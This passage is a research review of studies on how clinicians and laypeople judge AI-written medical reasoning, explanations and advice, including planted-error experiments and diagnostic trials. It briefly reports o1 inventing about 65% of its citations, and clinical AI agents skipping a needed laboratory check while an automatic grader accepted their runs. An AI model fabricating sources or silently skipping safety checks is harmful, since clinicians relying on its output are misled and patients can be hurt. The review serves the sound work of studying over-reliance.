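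Such blinding guards against prejudice for or against AI, but *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* found that only 41 of 142 studies explicitly reported it.

Median satisfaction with the models' answers was 4 out of 5 in both stages. The equal medians do not rule out an effect of knowing the source, because the dilemmas and the person questioning the model also changed between stages. When the physicians did not know the source, they rated the handmade answers somewhat higher for reliability, new information and clarity, but the difference in overall scores was not statistically significant.

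The models differed far more in their citations than in their satisfaction ratings. About 65% of o1's citations referred to works that do not exist, while OpenEvidence invented none, yet physicians were no more satisfied with OpenEvidence. Across the models, satisfaction was only weakly and inconsistently related to citation quality. Ben Shitrit and colleagues suggest automation bias as one explanation. Another possible explanation is that the physicians had little reason to look up the references, because the hospital's ethics board did not allow them to base care on the answers. The satisfaction questionnaire also did not ask about the citations, but covered things like clarity, length and time saved. Even so, the result weakens the case for treating a clinician's approval as proof that the sources are sound.

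The paper does not establish that physicians were satisfied with wrong answers. Advice with an invented reference may still be correct, and the paper states that it did not evaluate clinical accuracy. MedINT's press release, *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (2026), nevertheless claims that satisfaction did not correlate with "factual accuracy or clinical appropriateness". MedINT, whose clinical team collaborated on the study, sells software that helps clinicians verify sources. Several of the paper's authors work for the study's sponsor, although a blinded researcher who did not help collect the data did the analysis.

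Yan and colleagues compared physicians' judgements with correctness. After comparing the two reasoning traces, physicians ranked the final answers of o3 with tools, o3 without tools and GPT-4o by how willing they would be to adopt them. They ranked o3 with tools first in 49% of cases, o3 without tools in 32% and GPT-4o in 19%. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then checked whether each output contained the reference answer. The cases were hard, with images and no multiple-choice options, and o3 with tools was right in only 35% of them, even though the prompt allowed it to name up to five answers.

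The paper's figures give the following breakdown for the agentic version.

| Physician's ranking | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 105 | 49 | 68% |
| Second or third | 5 | 156 | 3% |

Here, the physicians ranked 95% of the right answers first and 24% of the wrong ones, so a first-place ranking multiplied the odds that an answer was right by about four. But they may have recognized the right answers from their own medical knowledge rather than by reading the trace.

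The physicians' preference for a trace was much weaker evidence that its answer was right. They preferred 265 agentic traces, but only 110 of the agentic answers were right, so at least 155 of the preferred traces led to a wrong answer. Even if every right answer had a preferred trace, at least 76% of the wrong answers did too. A preferred trace could therefore have multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.3 at most. The physicians were choosing between two traces and may not have found the better one convincing. Still, these figures are a reason not to treat a high preference score as a sign that a system's reasoning is reliable.

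Physicians had to rank one of the three answers first even when all three were wrong, so some of the 49 wrong answers they ranked first may have been the least bad choice. Yan and colleagues go too far in describing these 49 as over-reliance. The forced ranking also affects the paper's claim that physicians distrusted 53% of the right answers from o3 without tools, because if two models were right, one of them had to come second. To measure reliance, the researchers would have needed to let physicians reject all three answers or accept more than one.

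The physicians did not know which model had produced which trace, but a trace that shows literature searches and calculator results is easy to recognise. They could have trusted these traces more because the evidence was better, or because the searches made the reasoning look thorough. Giving physicians traces with irrelevant searches would help to distinguish between these explanations.

### Explanations that people prefer

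Doctors and patients want somewhat different explanations. According to *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report on a study of clinical scenarios, physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations that gave causes and mechanisms. The stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations, which *Imaginative Thought* defines as descriptions of how the AI's output would have changed if some of its inputs had been different. For the man with suspected pheochromocytoma, a mechanistic explanation might be that a tumour releases hormones that raise his blood pressure and make his heart race. A counterfactual explanation might be that the software would have ranked panic disorder first if he had not been sweating.

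Satisfaction matters because people may not read an explanation they dislike, but it may have little to do with the information in the explanation. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024), members of the public and medical students compared two methods of showing how much each input contributed to a prediction, Occlusion-1 and SHAP. They reported better understanding and more trust with Occlusion-1. When the researchers accounted for format, the only remaining advantage was for Occlusion-1 in text over SHAP in a chart. The participants seem to have preferred text to charts, whichever method produced the content.

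Evidence on which explanations clinicians prefer is still thin, and *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* identifies the types they value most as a gap in current knowledge. Better evidence on preferences would not show which explanations help clinicians judge how far to rely on an answer, and a popular explanation may make that judgment worse. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* uses the term "white box paradox" for the unwarranted trust that persuasive explanations of incorrect advice can create.

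## Which reasoning errors readers catch and which they miss

To find out which errors readers catch, researchers put a known error into a piece of reasoning and count how many readers object, because a clinician's rating of an explanation doesn't show which mistakes she noticed. Most of these experiments have used laypeople. Fewer have tested clinicians, and most of those used notes, summaries and messages, which contain little reasoning.

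### Planted errors in a chain of reasoning

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) recruited 800 US laypeople through the online task marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk for *Critical or Compliant?*. Each person saw a picture and a short description of a social situation, an AI's step-by-step argument about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the AI's verdict. The 400 situations came from a benchmark that labels each one acceptable or unacceptable. Each situation appeared once with each verdict, so half of the verdicts contradicted the benchmark's labels.

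The researchers started from arguments they had checked for errors. To make each flawed version, they had a model pick out the sentences on which the verdict most depended, then made one small edit. For an omission, they deleted one of these sentences and smoothed over the gap. For a contradiction, they rewrote one to deny its main claim, so that it contradicted an earlier step. For a hallucination, they added a plausible detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the description. Two annotators reviewed 120 of the altered arguments and found the intended error in 95.8% of them.

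Participants first said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then how much they agreed with the verdict, and finally whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements. The last two columns of the table show trust separately for verdicts that matched the benchmark's label and those that did not.

| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) | Trust, right verdict | Trust, wrong verdict |
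|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 | 4.45 | 1.97 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 | 3.72 | 1.98 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 | 3.10 | 1.55 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 | 3.02 | 1.43 |

Some participants also reported errors in sound arguments, so the detection rates overstate how well they could tell flawed arguments from sound ones. Suppose that 30 of 100 arguments lack a crucial step. At these rates, readers would object to about 12 of those 30 and to 11 of the 70 sound ones. Of the 77 arguments they accepted, 18 would still lack a step, so finding nothing wrong would lower the chance of an omission only from 30% to 24%. If the 30 flawed arguments contained contradictions instead, the chance of a contradiction would fall from 30% to 14%.

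People's trust followed the verdict more closely than the quality of the steps. Trust correlated strongly with agreement (0.82), while error detection correlated negatively and more weakly with both agreement (−0.29) and trust (−0.45). In the last two columns of the table, arguments with an invented detail that led to the right verdict received more trust (3.02) than flawless arguments that led to the wrong one (1.97).

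It is partly reasonable for people with firm moral views to trust a system less when it disagrees with them, because the question was about trusting it with similar judgements. But disagreement also affected what people said about the reasoning. They reported an error in 4% of flawless arguments with right verdicts and 27% of those with wrong verdicts. For arguments with omissions, the rates were 31% and 48%. Disagreement therefore made people more likely to report an error, but it did not widen the gap in reporting rates between flawed and flawless arguments, which was 27 percentage points with right verdicts and 21 with wrong ones.

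When participants missed a flaw, they trusted the system about as much as when the argument was sound (an average of 3.12, against 3.23). When they noticed one, the average was 1.99. Park and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that agreement makes people less attentive. The fixed order of the questions may also have strengthened the link between noticing a flaw and trusting the system less, since participants who had just reported an error might have felt obliged to lower their later ratings.

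The researchers also varied the tone, using words such as "might" and "perhaps" in some arguments and "clearly" and "definitely" in others. Confident wording made participants less likely to report errors. They reported them 50.4% of the time with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording, while agreement and trust hardly changed. These percentages appear to include the sound arguments, since the rates for the three kinds of flawed argument average 58%. Part of the drop may therefore be due to fewer false alarms.

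### Why a missing step is hard to see

Suppose the AI is now planning treatment for the man with suspected pheochromocytoma. It reasons that the tumour's hormones are making his heart race, that beta-blockers slow the heart, and that he should therefore start one. Both premises are true, but the reasoning omits that he must first take an alpha-blocker, a drug that relaxes the blood vessels. A beta-blocker alone can let the hormones narrow his vessels and drive his blood pressure dangerously high.

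To catch the missing alpha-blocker, the clinician has to know that it should have been included and notice that it is absent, because there is no sentence about it to check. She could have caught a contradiction, such as the AI calling the patient's blood pressure normal after quoting 178/104, by comparing the two sentences, and an invented sister with the same tumour by checking his notes.

People often leave out obvious premises, and readers may also supply them without realising it. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have thought a deleted sentence was too obvious to mention, in which case the 39.4% partly reflects disagreement about what counts as an error. This habit is risky in medicine because the reader may supply a premise that is false for the patient, such as that the patient is already taking the alpha-blocker.

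A missing step is even easier to overlook when the answer is still right. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) examined AI agents that look up patient data and place orders. An automatic grader accepted 587 of their runs. In nine of these, the agent was right to order nothing but had never retrieved the laboratory result needed to justify that decision. When the researchers removed a laboratory check from 38 other runs, the grader accepted every one. A clinician who looked only at the final order would probably accept them too, and so might not notice that an agent was skipping a check that the next patient needed.

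Omissions also seem to be common. They were the most frequent error when Park and colleagues examined the reasoning of six models, and reviews of AI-written medical text point the same way:

- A study by Grolleau and co-workers, which *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* tabulates, found omissions in 25 of 100 clinical summaries and hallucinations in 2.
- Asgari and co-workers, whom *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites, had clinicians annotate 12,999 sentences from AI-generated notes and found an omission rate of 3.45% and a hallucination rate of 1.47%.

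When a summary or note leaves out facts, a clinician who relies on it misses them, just as a model reasoning from it would. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* tested software that drafts notes from consultations and found that the software most often left out psychosocial context, normal findings and symptoms the patient had reported. Omitting normal findings is worrying because doctors use them to rule out diagnoses.

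Language models have the same difficulty when they act as checkers. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, gave models the transcript of a consultation and two versions of the clinical note, one complete and one with an error, and had them score each note separately. When the error was an added or altered fact, the models gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs. When it was a deleted fact, they did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, where 50% is chance. Better wording of the question did not solve the problem. Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but it still found a missing fact in only 25% to 37% of the flawed notes.

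Park and colleagues found that the question mattered more in their own test of models. A model caught 31% of omissions when asked only whether the reasoning contained an error, and 79% when given definitions of the three error types, with no increase in false alarms. It caught 90% when told to look for a missing premise, but also objected to half of the sound arguments. The human participants had received only the general question, so they might have found more omissions with a more specific one, but the experiment did not test this.

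### Readers who cannot check the answer

Park and colleagues' participants could at least consult their own moral views, but *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* gave people problems that most of them could not solve. High-school graduates judged AI answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from the entrance exam for India's institutes of technology. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

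The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. The first group saw only the problem and the answer. The second also saw the full reasoning trace of DeepSeek R1, the model that had answered the question, and the third saw another model's summary of that trace. The fourth read a post-hoc explanation in support of the answer, and the fifth read a two-sided explanation with arguments for and against it.

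False trust is the share of wrong answers among those the reader judges correct. A reader who accepted answers at random would have a false trust of 50% here, because half of the answers were wrong. A more accurate AI would lower that figure even if the reader's judgement did not improve.

| What the reader saw | Judged correct | False trust | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
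| Answer only | 57.3% | 47.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full trace | 64.5% | 41.9% | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 43.6% | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Reasons for the answer | 66.0% | 43.9% | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Reasons for and against | 57.3% | 40.9% | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The two-sided explanation did best. People accepted more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones with it than with the bare answer. One plausible reason is that it gives the reader an objection she would not have thought of. In the pheochromocytoma case, the argument against might be that decongestants can cause similar attacks and nobody has asked the man about them.

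However, the paper's account of the other conditions doesn't match its figures. False trust was highest with the bare answer, which a footnote attributes to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects, yet the paper concludes that traces and post-hoc explanations significantly increased false trust compared with the bare answer. The full trace helped, because it raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. Only the one-sided post-hoc explanation made people accept more wrong answers. The summary improved both rates, though by smaller margins than the two-sided explanation, which the paper calls the only one to improve both.

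None of the displays helped much. Readers who saw only the answer were 1.1 times as likely to be convinced by a right answer as by a wrong one. This ratio, *a*/*b*, was 1.3 for the summary and the one-sided explanation, and 1.4 for the full trace and the two-sided explanation. If readers accept the answers that convince them, and the AI is right 73% of the time, a ratio of 1.4 would raise the chance that an accepted answer is right to about 79%.

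The differences between the displays are also uncertain. Each percentage for right or wrong answers comes from roughly 100 judgements, so the margin of error is about ten points either way, and wider still because each person made several judgements. The one-point gap in false trust between the two-sided explanation and the full trace is too small to show a difference by itself. The case for the two-sided explanation depends mainly on readers accepting fewer wrong answers with it, 46.9% against 54.0% with the trace, and chance could explain that gap too.

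Participants also rated whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They found the one-sided post-hoc explanation helpful 83.0% of the time and the full trace only 56.5% of the time, even though a different model had written the post-hoc explanation. Participants judged 86.7% of answers correct when they found the trace helpful, but only 35.6% when they did not. Helpfulness was a weak clue to correctness, because the paper's figures imply that 45% of the answers with "helpful" traces were wrong, compared with 56% of the rest. Participants were right more often about the answers whose traces they found unhelpful (66.7% against 55.8%).

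The effect of an explanation depended on whether participants said they knew the answer. When they said they could not solve the problem, their judgements were right 46.7% of the time with the bare answer, 56.7% with the two-sided explanation and 58.9% with the full trace. When they said they knew the answer, their judgements were right 80.0% of the time with the bare answer and 61.5% with the two-sided explanation. This last group is probably small, but reading a case against a right answer might well lead a knowledgeable reader to reject it.

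### Flawed reasons for a right answer

Readers who notice a mistake in the reasoning behind a correct answer have to decide whether it should count against the answer. *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study from the CHI conference on human-computer interaction, examined this situation with 68 laypeople. Each participant entered six factual questions into a chat interface and received answers with written rationales, three sound and three flawed. One question was whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The answer was no in both versions, but the flawed rationale first placed Miami in California and then reversed itself.

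Participants accepted 94% of the answers that came with sound rationales and 86% of those with flawed ones. Their trust in the information was also lower when the rationales were flawed, at 3.81 on a five-point scale compared with 4.09. In comments, some said they checked each step, and several said a mismatch between the reasoning and the answer made them wary even when the answer seemed right.

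The 86% result shows that a serious factual mistake in the reasoning did little to stop readers from accepting an answer that looked right, which is compatible with Park and colleagues' finding about verdicts. It does not measure over-reliance, because anyone who knows where Miami is should accept the answer and ignore the rationale.

Sun and colleagues also ended some rationales with a statement that the AI was certain or uncertain. Acceptance was 96% with the certain version, 91% with no such statement and 84% with the uncertain one. The 12-percentage-point gap between certain and uncertain was larger than the 8-point gap between sound and flawed reasoning. Whether the rationale appeared immediately, after a delay or at the press of a button made no significant difference.

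Confident language raised trust in Sun and colleagues' experiment but not in Park and colleagues', which may be due to differences in design. Sun and colleagues used an explicit statement of certainty and showed each participant all the versions, so participants could compare them. Park and colleagues changed individual words within the argument and showed each participant only one tone. In both studies, though, confident language made readers more accepting in some way, even though it did not improve the reasoning.

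### What clinicians catch

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises an experiment that Biro and co-workers published in 2025. Twenty primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers examined whether the physicians' edits removed them before the replies went out. According to epocrates, a clinical reference service, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to address the errors adequately. If that range is the count for each error, only 25–35% of the physicians corrected any given one.

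A planted-error study by Biro and co-workers does not support the idea that doctors find omissions especially hard to catch. Fox and colleagues, citing the study, report that physicians caught omissions at about the same rate as objective errors, and suggest that only machine checkers have particular trouble with omissions. However, the laypeople studied by Park and colleagues had the same trouble, so medical knowledge may explain the difference. A doctor knows what a reply about chest pain should contain and can therefore notice when something is missing. But the study planted only a handful of errors, too few to compare error types with much confidence, and the physicians caught so few of either type that a difference would have been hard to detect.

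Clinicians do better in some studies where their only task is checking. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) compared physicians with language models at finding errors in clinical notes. The physicians consistently noticed subtle breaks in cause and effect that the models often missed. For example, one model failed to detect that a treatment recommendation didn't fit earlier measurements of the patient's circulation.

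In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a clinician caught a reason that the AI had invented. Its summary of a simulated record attributed an increase in diabetes medication to "worsening control". The full record showed that the dose had gone up because the patient tolerated the starting dose of metformin, and that the repeat blood test had not yet been done. Worsening control is the reason a doctor would expect, so the clinician could not have caught the error from medical knowledge alone and had to open the record.

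Clinicians can also notice omissions in real work. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* collected 147 comments from 10 physicians on AI summaries of patients' charts. Where the physicians reported inaccuracies, they mentioned missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations. The share of omissions they caught is unknown, because nobody knows how many they overlooked. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts notes from speech, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, but warns that omissions may be particularly hard to identify.

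### Shuffled reasons for an insulin dose

In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested an AI system that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients, including by showing clinicians explanations the researchers had deliberately altered. With each dose, the system lists the factors that most influenced the recommendation and shows how each one raised or lowered the dose. Eight clinicians, four junior and four more senior, chose a dose on their own, then after seeing the AI's dose, and then after seeing the explanation as well.

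In 10 cases, the researchers secretly shuffled the explanation so that factors were paired with the wrong effects. For example, a high blood glucose reading might appear as a reason to give less insulin. Experts checked that none of the shuffled explanations happened to describe a rare but plausible clinical situation. The recommended dose did not change, so clinicians who ignored the explanation would not have been at a disadvantage.

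He and colleagues scored the AI's benefit by combining the accuracy of the clinicians' doses with their confidence. The benefit seen with genuine explanations weakened and sometimes reversed when the explanations were shuffled, and junior doctors were the most affected. The clinicians were evidently paying attention to the explanations, even though they could have simply copied the AI's number.

It is less clear how the clinicians interpreted the shuffled explanations. They might have believed the false reasons and moved away from a good dose, which would be a failure to detect the error. Or they might have recognized the reasons as nonsense and become less confident, which would be a sensible response. The combined score can fall in either case, and the study does not report whether the clinicians noticed anything wrong. The sample was also very small, and the clinicians all went through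 the stages in the same order, though with at least a week between stages.

### How far the lay results carry over

Park and colleagues planted different kinds of error in a reasoning trace and counted how many readers noticed each kind. None of these clinician studies did this, so applying the lay results to doctors is a matter of judgement, and some are more likely than others to hold.

The detection rates themselves probably do not carry over to clinicians. A cardiologist reading about a heart rhythm has a patient record, a guideline and training in what a complete argument looks like, all of which laypeople judging a moral argument lack. She should therefore catch more errors, including more omissions. But we cannot assume that she will, because the physicians in Biro and co-workers' study had the relevant training and still let most of the errors through. Park and colleagues also made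 detection easier for their lay participants by asking them outright whether the reasoning contained an error, while a clinician on a ward has to think of that question herself.

Clinicians probably share the tendency to judge reasoning by its conclusion, since they tend to compare the AI's argument with their own diagnosis. If they behave like Park and colleagues' participants, they will be too lenient with arguments for the diagnosis they favour and will find fault with sound arguments against it. That would be especially harmful when the AI is right and the clinician is wrong, because she would be most inclined to dismiss the AI's reasoning when it could correct her.

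The false-trust results are most relevant to clinicians working outside their field. A general practitioner reading an argument about a rare neurological disease is in much the same position as a high-school graduate reading a hard physics solution. Two-sided explanations are a promising idea for such a reader, but the evidence for them is weak. The same experiment gives some reason to expect that they could do harm when the reader is a specialist who already knows the answer, though none of these studies tested that on doctors.

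## Whether written reasoning improves clinical decisions

Noticing a flaw in an argument helps a patient only if it changes the decision. Two experiments measured decisions made with written reasoning from an AI. Their conclusions are opposite, but their results conflict much less. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, concluded that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists correct the AI's mistakes. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, concluded that explanations make medical students' decisions worse whenever the AI is wrong.

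### Radiologists with advice from GPT-4

Spitzer and colleagues recruited 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 cases from the Image Challenge, a series of diagnostic puzzles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case consisted of a few sentences about the patient and one or two CT or MRI images. The journal offers a choice of answers, but the radiologists had to type in their own diagnosis.

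The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from OpenAI's GPT-4. For the first kind, they only asked the model to diagnose the patient, and it gave a short answer. For the second, they asked for a list of diagnoses with explanations, and the model gave a ranked list of five. For the third, they asked it to diagnose the patient and explain step by step. They left any mistakes in the output.

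One case was a woman of 59 with pain in an eye that had been blind for years, a mass in the eye socket, and further masses in her liver. She had uveal melanoma, a cancer that starts inside the eye. Spitzer and colleagues print all three pieces of advice:

- The short answer was metastatic cancer, probably from the eye and possibly a melanoma.
- The list put metastatic carcinoma first, followed by four other conditions, and left out melanoma altogether.
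- The step-by-step answer was metastatic melanoma of the eye, with six reasons.

One of the six reasons is headed "Pathological Confirmation", although the case description includes no pathology result. The diagnosis also comes before the reasons, so this "chain-of-thought" output is closer to a post-hoc explanation than a reasoning trace.

The table shows the main results. Each range for following advice covers cases with correct and incorrect AI explanations. For the ranked list, following the advice means giving the first diagnosis listed.

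| | Short answer | Ranked list | Step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| AI's first diagnosis right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Gain in accuracy over no AI, in percentage points | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| 95% confidence interval for the gain | −1.8 to 11.8 | −4.0 to 9.0 | 5.3 to 19.2 |
| Followed right advice | 81.2–90.1% | 75.0–87.7% | 90.8–94.0% |
| Followed wrong advice | 25.0–30.6% | 63.3–80.0% | 30.4% |

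Only the step-by-step group did significantly better than the 24 radiologists who worked without AI. It was also 7.2 points more accurate than the short-answer group (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points more accurate than the list group.

Spitzer and colleagues attribute this to radiologists being able to judge the advice better when they could read the reasoning. The results for wrong advice support that explanation when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the ranked list, but not when it is compared with the short answer. Radiologists followed wrong advice 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and about 28% of the time with short answers, an estimate based on the group sizes. The margin of error on that difference is more than ten percentage points either way, so although there is no sign that the reasoning helped, some benefit or harm is possible.

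The step-by-step group's lead over the short-answer group seems to have come from cases where the AI was right. The AI was right in 16 of the 20 cases with step-by-step prompting and in 15 with the short prompt. The published percentages imply that radiologists followed correct advice about 92% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 89% with short answers. Correct answers that matched the AI's therefore made up about 74% of all answers in the step-by-step group (80% × 92%) and 67% in the short-answer group (75% × 89%). This difference of about seven points accounts for the step-by-step group's whole lead.

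Flaws in the reasoning also had little effect. When the step-by-step diagnosis was right, radiologists followed it 94.0% of the time if its explanation was incorrect and 90.8% if the explanation was correct. They may have recognised the right diagnosis and ignored the explanation, as Sun and colleagues' lay participants seem to have done with the question about Miami. That would be sensible, but it would mean that the reasoning had not persuaded them.

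When the AI was wrong, radiologists overrode its short answers about as often as its step-by-step ones. The experiment therefore doesn't support the public statement by LMU Munich, where several of the researchers work, that short answers can encourage misplaced confidence. LMU said the same of "unelaborated lists", but GPT-4 justified each of the five diagnoses in its lists. The lists did have a serious problem, because radiologists mostly chose the first diagnosis even when the right one was second, as it was in three of the seven cases where the first was wrong.

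### Unequal advice

The advice given to the three AI groups differed in quality as well as form, because GPT-4 generated new answers for each prompt. Its step-by-step answers were five percentage points more accurate than its short answers, a difference of one case that could easily be chance (P = 0.705). That case still affects the comparison, because all 23 radiologists in the step-by-step group received the extra correct answer, which could raise the group's accuracy by up to about 4.6 points.

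Spitzer and colleagues checked for this problem by keeping only the cases in which the AI's diagnosis and explanation were right in all three groups or wrong in all three. Step-by-step reasoning then made no significant difference. The article's text garbles the figures by giving two accuracies for the short-answer group. However, all the percentages correspond to whole numbers of answers if eight cases remained and 77.6% belongs to the radiologists without AI. On that reading, accuracy was as follows:

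| Display | Correct answers in the eight cases | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 149 of 192 | 77.6% |
| Short answer | 172 of 192 | 89.6% |
| Ranked list | 230 of 240 | 95.8% |
| Step-by-step | 173 of 184 | 94.0% |

The ranked list had the smallest gain over all 20 cases but comes out slightly ahead in the eight cases this check keeps. Spitzer and colleagues object that the check removes the cases in which the AI's support made the most difference. Their objection is fair, and nearly perfect scores on the remaining eight leave little room for any display to outperform the others. With scores that high, the AI must have been right in nearly all eight, so the check cannot show whether reasoning helps radiologists catch the AI's errors.

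In their other check, the researchers kept all the cases and used a regression to adjust for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. The odds of a correct answer were still about 1.7 times as high in the step-by-step group as in the short-answer group. This is the best evidence that the form of the advice mattered, but it relies on a statistical adjustment to separate form from accuracy. The researchers could have shown every group the same diagnoses instead.

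The short answers also contained some reasoning, so the study compared more reasoning with less. They averaged 63 words, against 189 for the step-by-step ones, and the example above mentions the mass in the eye and the spread to other organs. When the researchers adjusted for text length and the time radiologists took, the step-by-step group's lead over the short-answer group fell to 2.5 points. That figure is hard to interpret because length is part of what makes step-by-step reasoning different, and the reasoning may work by making radiologists take more time.

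### Medical students with advice from GPT-4o

Khanna and colleagues avoided the problem of unequal advice. They recruited 257 clinical-year students at a medical school in Wuhan, China, and gave each 15 questions about which of five medicines a patient should receive. The advice came from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, which had answered 73.4% of the full bank of 817 questions correctly. The students averaged 61.7% on a short test beforehand.

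Half of the students saw an explanation with each recommendation, and half did not. Within each half, some saw a single recommended medicine, and others saw the AI's top two with percentages, such as 70% and 30%. The recommendations work out to 11 right and four wrong for every student, so the advice was equally accurate with and without explanations.

In one question, a 68-year-old man who has had a heart attack needs a drug for his blood fats. His LDL cholesterol is 2.9 and his triglycerides are 5.9. The AI gives 70% to atorvastatin, a statin, and 30% to fenofibrate, which mainly lowers triglycerides. It explains that patients at very high risk should have a statin first. A student can check every measurement in this explanation against the question, but she can't learn from doing so which of the two abnormalities should be treated first.

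Before seeing the advice, the students each divided 100 percentage points among the five medicines according to how likely they thought each was to be right, and predicted how concentrated their estimates would be after the advice. They then read the advice and divided the points again. "Accuracy" in this experiment means the probability a student placed on the right medicine.

The payment rule rewarded students for reporting their true beliefs. For each set of estimates, a student earned 2 yuan minus the sum of the squared differences between her probabilities and the truth (1 for the right medicine, 0 for the others). Suppose she thinks there is a 70% chance that atorvastatin is right and a 30% chance that fenofibrate is. If she reports those figures, she will earn 1.58 yuan on average. If she reports 100% for atorvastatin instead, she will earn 1.40 yuan on average.

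| | AI right, no explanation | AI right, explanation | AI wrong, no explanation | AI wrong, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability on the right medicine | 87.4% | 93.7% | 14.3% | 9.4% |
| Implied accuracy of the AI | 83.9% | 88.2% | 75.8% | 79.2% |
| Concentration of estimates (0.2 to 1) | 0.890 | 0.922 | 0.840 | 0.886 |

Explanations led to a gain of 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and a loss of 4.9 when it was wrong. Since the AI was right 73% of the time, the net gain was 3.3 points. The loss is less certain than the gain. A model that allowed for differences between students estimated the loss at 4.4 points, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 8.6.

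The explanations also made students more certain of their answers, and slightly more so when the AI was wrong. But most of the damage from wrong advice came from the recommendation itself. Students who saw a wrong recommendation without reasons placed only 14.3% of their points on the right medicine, less than the 20% it would have received from an even split.

### How persuasive the explanations were

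Khanna and colleagues compare the students with an ideal reader who knows how accurate the AI is and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. They assume that when the AI is wrong, it is equally likely to choose any of the other four medicines. If *μ* is the AI's accuracy, the ideal reader should multiply her odds on the recommended medicine by 4*μ*/(1 − *μ*), which is about 10.8 when *μ* is 73%. To represent the effect of an explanation, the researchers add a persuasiveness factor:

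odds after the advice = odds before × 4*μ*/(1 − *μ*) × exp(*λq*)

Here, *q* is how good the explanation seems and *λ* is how much that sways the reader. If *λ* is zero, the factor is 1 and the explanation has no effect. The central assumption is that explanations seem equally good on average whether the AI is right or wrong. The same factor then pushes the reader towards both right and wrong answers.

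The formula also works in reverse, giving the AI accuracy that would justify the change in a student's estimate after the advice. Khanna and colleagues call this the implied accuracy. Suppose a student gives atorvastatin a 30% probability, reads that the AI recommends it, and moves to 85%. An ideal reader would have moved to about 82%. The student's larger change implies an AI accuracy of about 77%. The paper uses the same example but gives an implied accuracy of about 85%, which doesn't follow from its formula.

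When the AI was right and gave an explanation, the average implied accuracy was 88.2%. The odds that an answer is right are 2.7 to 1 at 73% accuracy and 7.5 to 1 at 88.2%, so the higher figure is justified only if convincing reasons are about 2.8 times as likely for a right answer as for a wrong one. For example, if 90% of right answers came with convincing reasons, only about 32% of wrong ones could. The experiment with entrance-exam questions found ratios of 1.3 to 1.4 for the same kind of comparison, so the students probably trusted the AI too much.

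The explanations account for only about four of the 15 points by which implied accuracy exceeded the AI's real accuracy of 73%, because implied accuracy was already 83.9% without them. Students may also have had good reason to exceed 73% in these cases, since a suggestion can remind someone of a fact she knows. Implied accuracy was nine points lower when the AI was wrong, which suggests that students had some ability to tell correct suggestions from wrong ones. But the gap was already eight points without explanations, so the explanations hardly improved that ability.

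The data are therefore roughly consistent with the assumption that the explanations were equally persuasive, but Khanna and colleagues did not test this directly, which would have required asking students how convincing they found each explanation. They also report that explanations made students revise their estimates more, particularly after wrong advice, and treat this as a loss of discernment. That measure is ambiguous, because a student who already favours the right medicine has little to revise when the AI agrees with her and much more when it disagrees.

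### Percentages beside the explanation

The explanations did more harm in the groups that saw percentages, although percentages might be expected to make readers more cautious. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered the probability readers placed on the right medicine by 6.6 points with percentages and by 3.1 points with a single recommendation. Khanna and colleagues conclude that an explanation can make an uncertain recommendation seem certain.

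| AI wrong | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| Top two with percentages | 18.2% | 11.6% |

The table suggests a milder conclusion. When the AI was wrong, percentages alone gave students some protection, and adding explanations removed most of it. Students who saw both still did slightly better in those cases than students who saw a single recommendation, with or without reasons. Given the margins of error, the difference between a loss of 6.6 points and one of 3.1 could also be due to chance.

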